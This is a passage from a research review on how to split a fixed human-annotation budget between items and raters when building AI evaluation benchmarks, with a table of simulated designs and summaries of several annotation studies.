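| Dataset | Accuracy: judgments | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: judgments | Total variation: raters per item |
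| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends adding items when measuring agreement with the majority and adding raters when measuring the range of opinion. But some of the best designs contain very few items. For example, 250 judgments with 240 raters per item cover only about one tweet. This can work in the simulation because the worse model has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model may be worse on only some items, so a test with one item would be unreliable.

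*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) also found that up to 100 responses per item can be better than fewer at a fixed budget, and it too treated the responses as anonymous. Other studies found it better to rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels across items was better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant in 14. The first additional label on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.18 to 0.58 nats, depending on the dataset, and the second reduced it by only 0.07 to 0.22.

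The number of raters can also vary with the difficulty of the item. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of text and audio preferences, proposes two raters when AI ratings clearly favour one response and three when the ratings are close. One human rating matched the full panel's choice on 76 to 78 percent of the clearest prompts but only 49 to 52 percent of the closest. This policy needs a third fewer ratings on the clear prompts, but it would be risky for finding preference types. If the AI ratings reflect majority taste, it could collect the fewest answers on questions where a minority firmly disagrees.

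### Experiments that vary judgments per rater

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) divides a fixed number of pairwise comparisons among different numbers of judges. Adding judges improved the ranking when there were many comparisons, but could make it worse when there were few, because each judge's results became too noisy. One judgment per person is therefore not always best, even for estimating a single ranking, if the method also has to learn something about each judge.

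Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, used real choices between compressed images and varied the number of raters and the number of comparisons per rater separately. Each change also altered the total number of comparisons, so the experiment does not show how to divide a fixed budget. Their model assumes that everyone shares one ranking but that each rater sometimes guesses at random. It outperformed a model that ignores rater quality only when there were enough raters and enough comparisons from each. Among raters who had not passed a screening test, it identified the best compression method in 61 percent of resampled datasets, compared with 24 percent for the simpler model. It would treat someone with a consistent minority preference as a low-quality rater.

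Barreto and colleagues varied the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100 while keeping the judgments per rater roughly constant. Accuracy for new people rose with the number of raters, but so did the total amount of data.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier kind of analysis while tracking raters across items. When the same DICES raters judged every item, the lowest p-value for accuracy with 5,000 judgments was 0.045, compared with 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each item. In the first design, the number of raters per item is also the total number of raters, so increasing it at a fixed budget leaves fewer judgments per rater. For the average error in the label distribution, the best design with 1,000 judgments had 100 raters judging ten items each.

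The required budget rose more sharply for toxic comments, which raters had labelled in batches of 20. Keeping each batch's raters together increased the number of judgments needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Batches are also a poor design for finding types, because few people answer the same questions. Homan and colleagues report five raters per comment, so only about five people answered any three questions in the same batch, even though each rater gave at least 20 judgments.

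None of these experiments tried to recover preference types. DICES-350 would allow a direct test because its ratings are complete. Researchers could compare 100 raters giving ten judgments each with 20 raters giving 50 each, and check which division yields types closer to those estimated from the full data.
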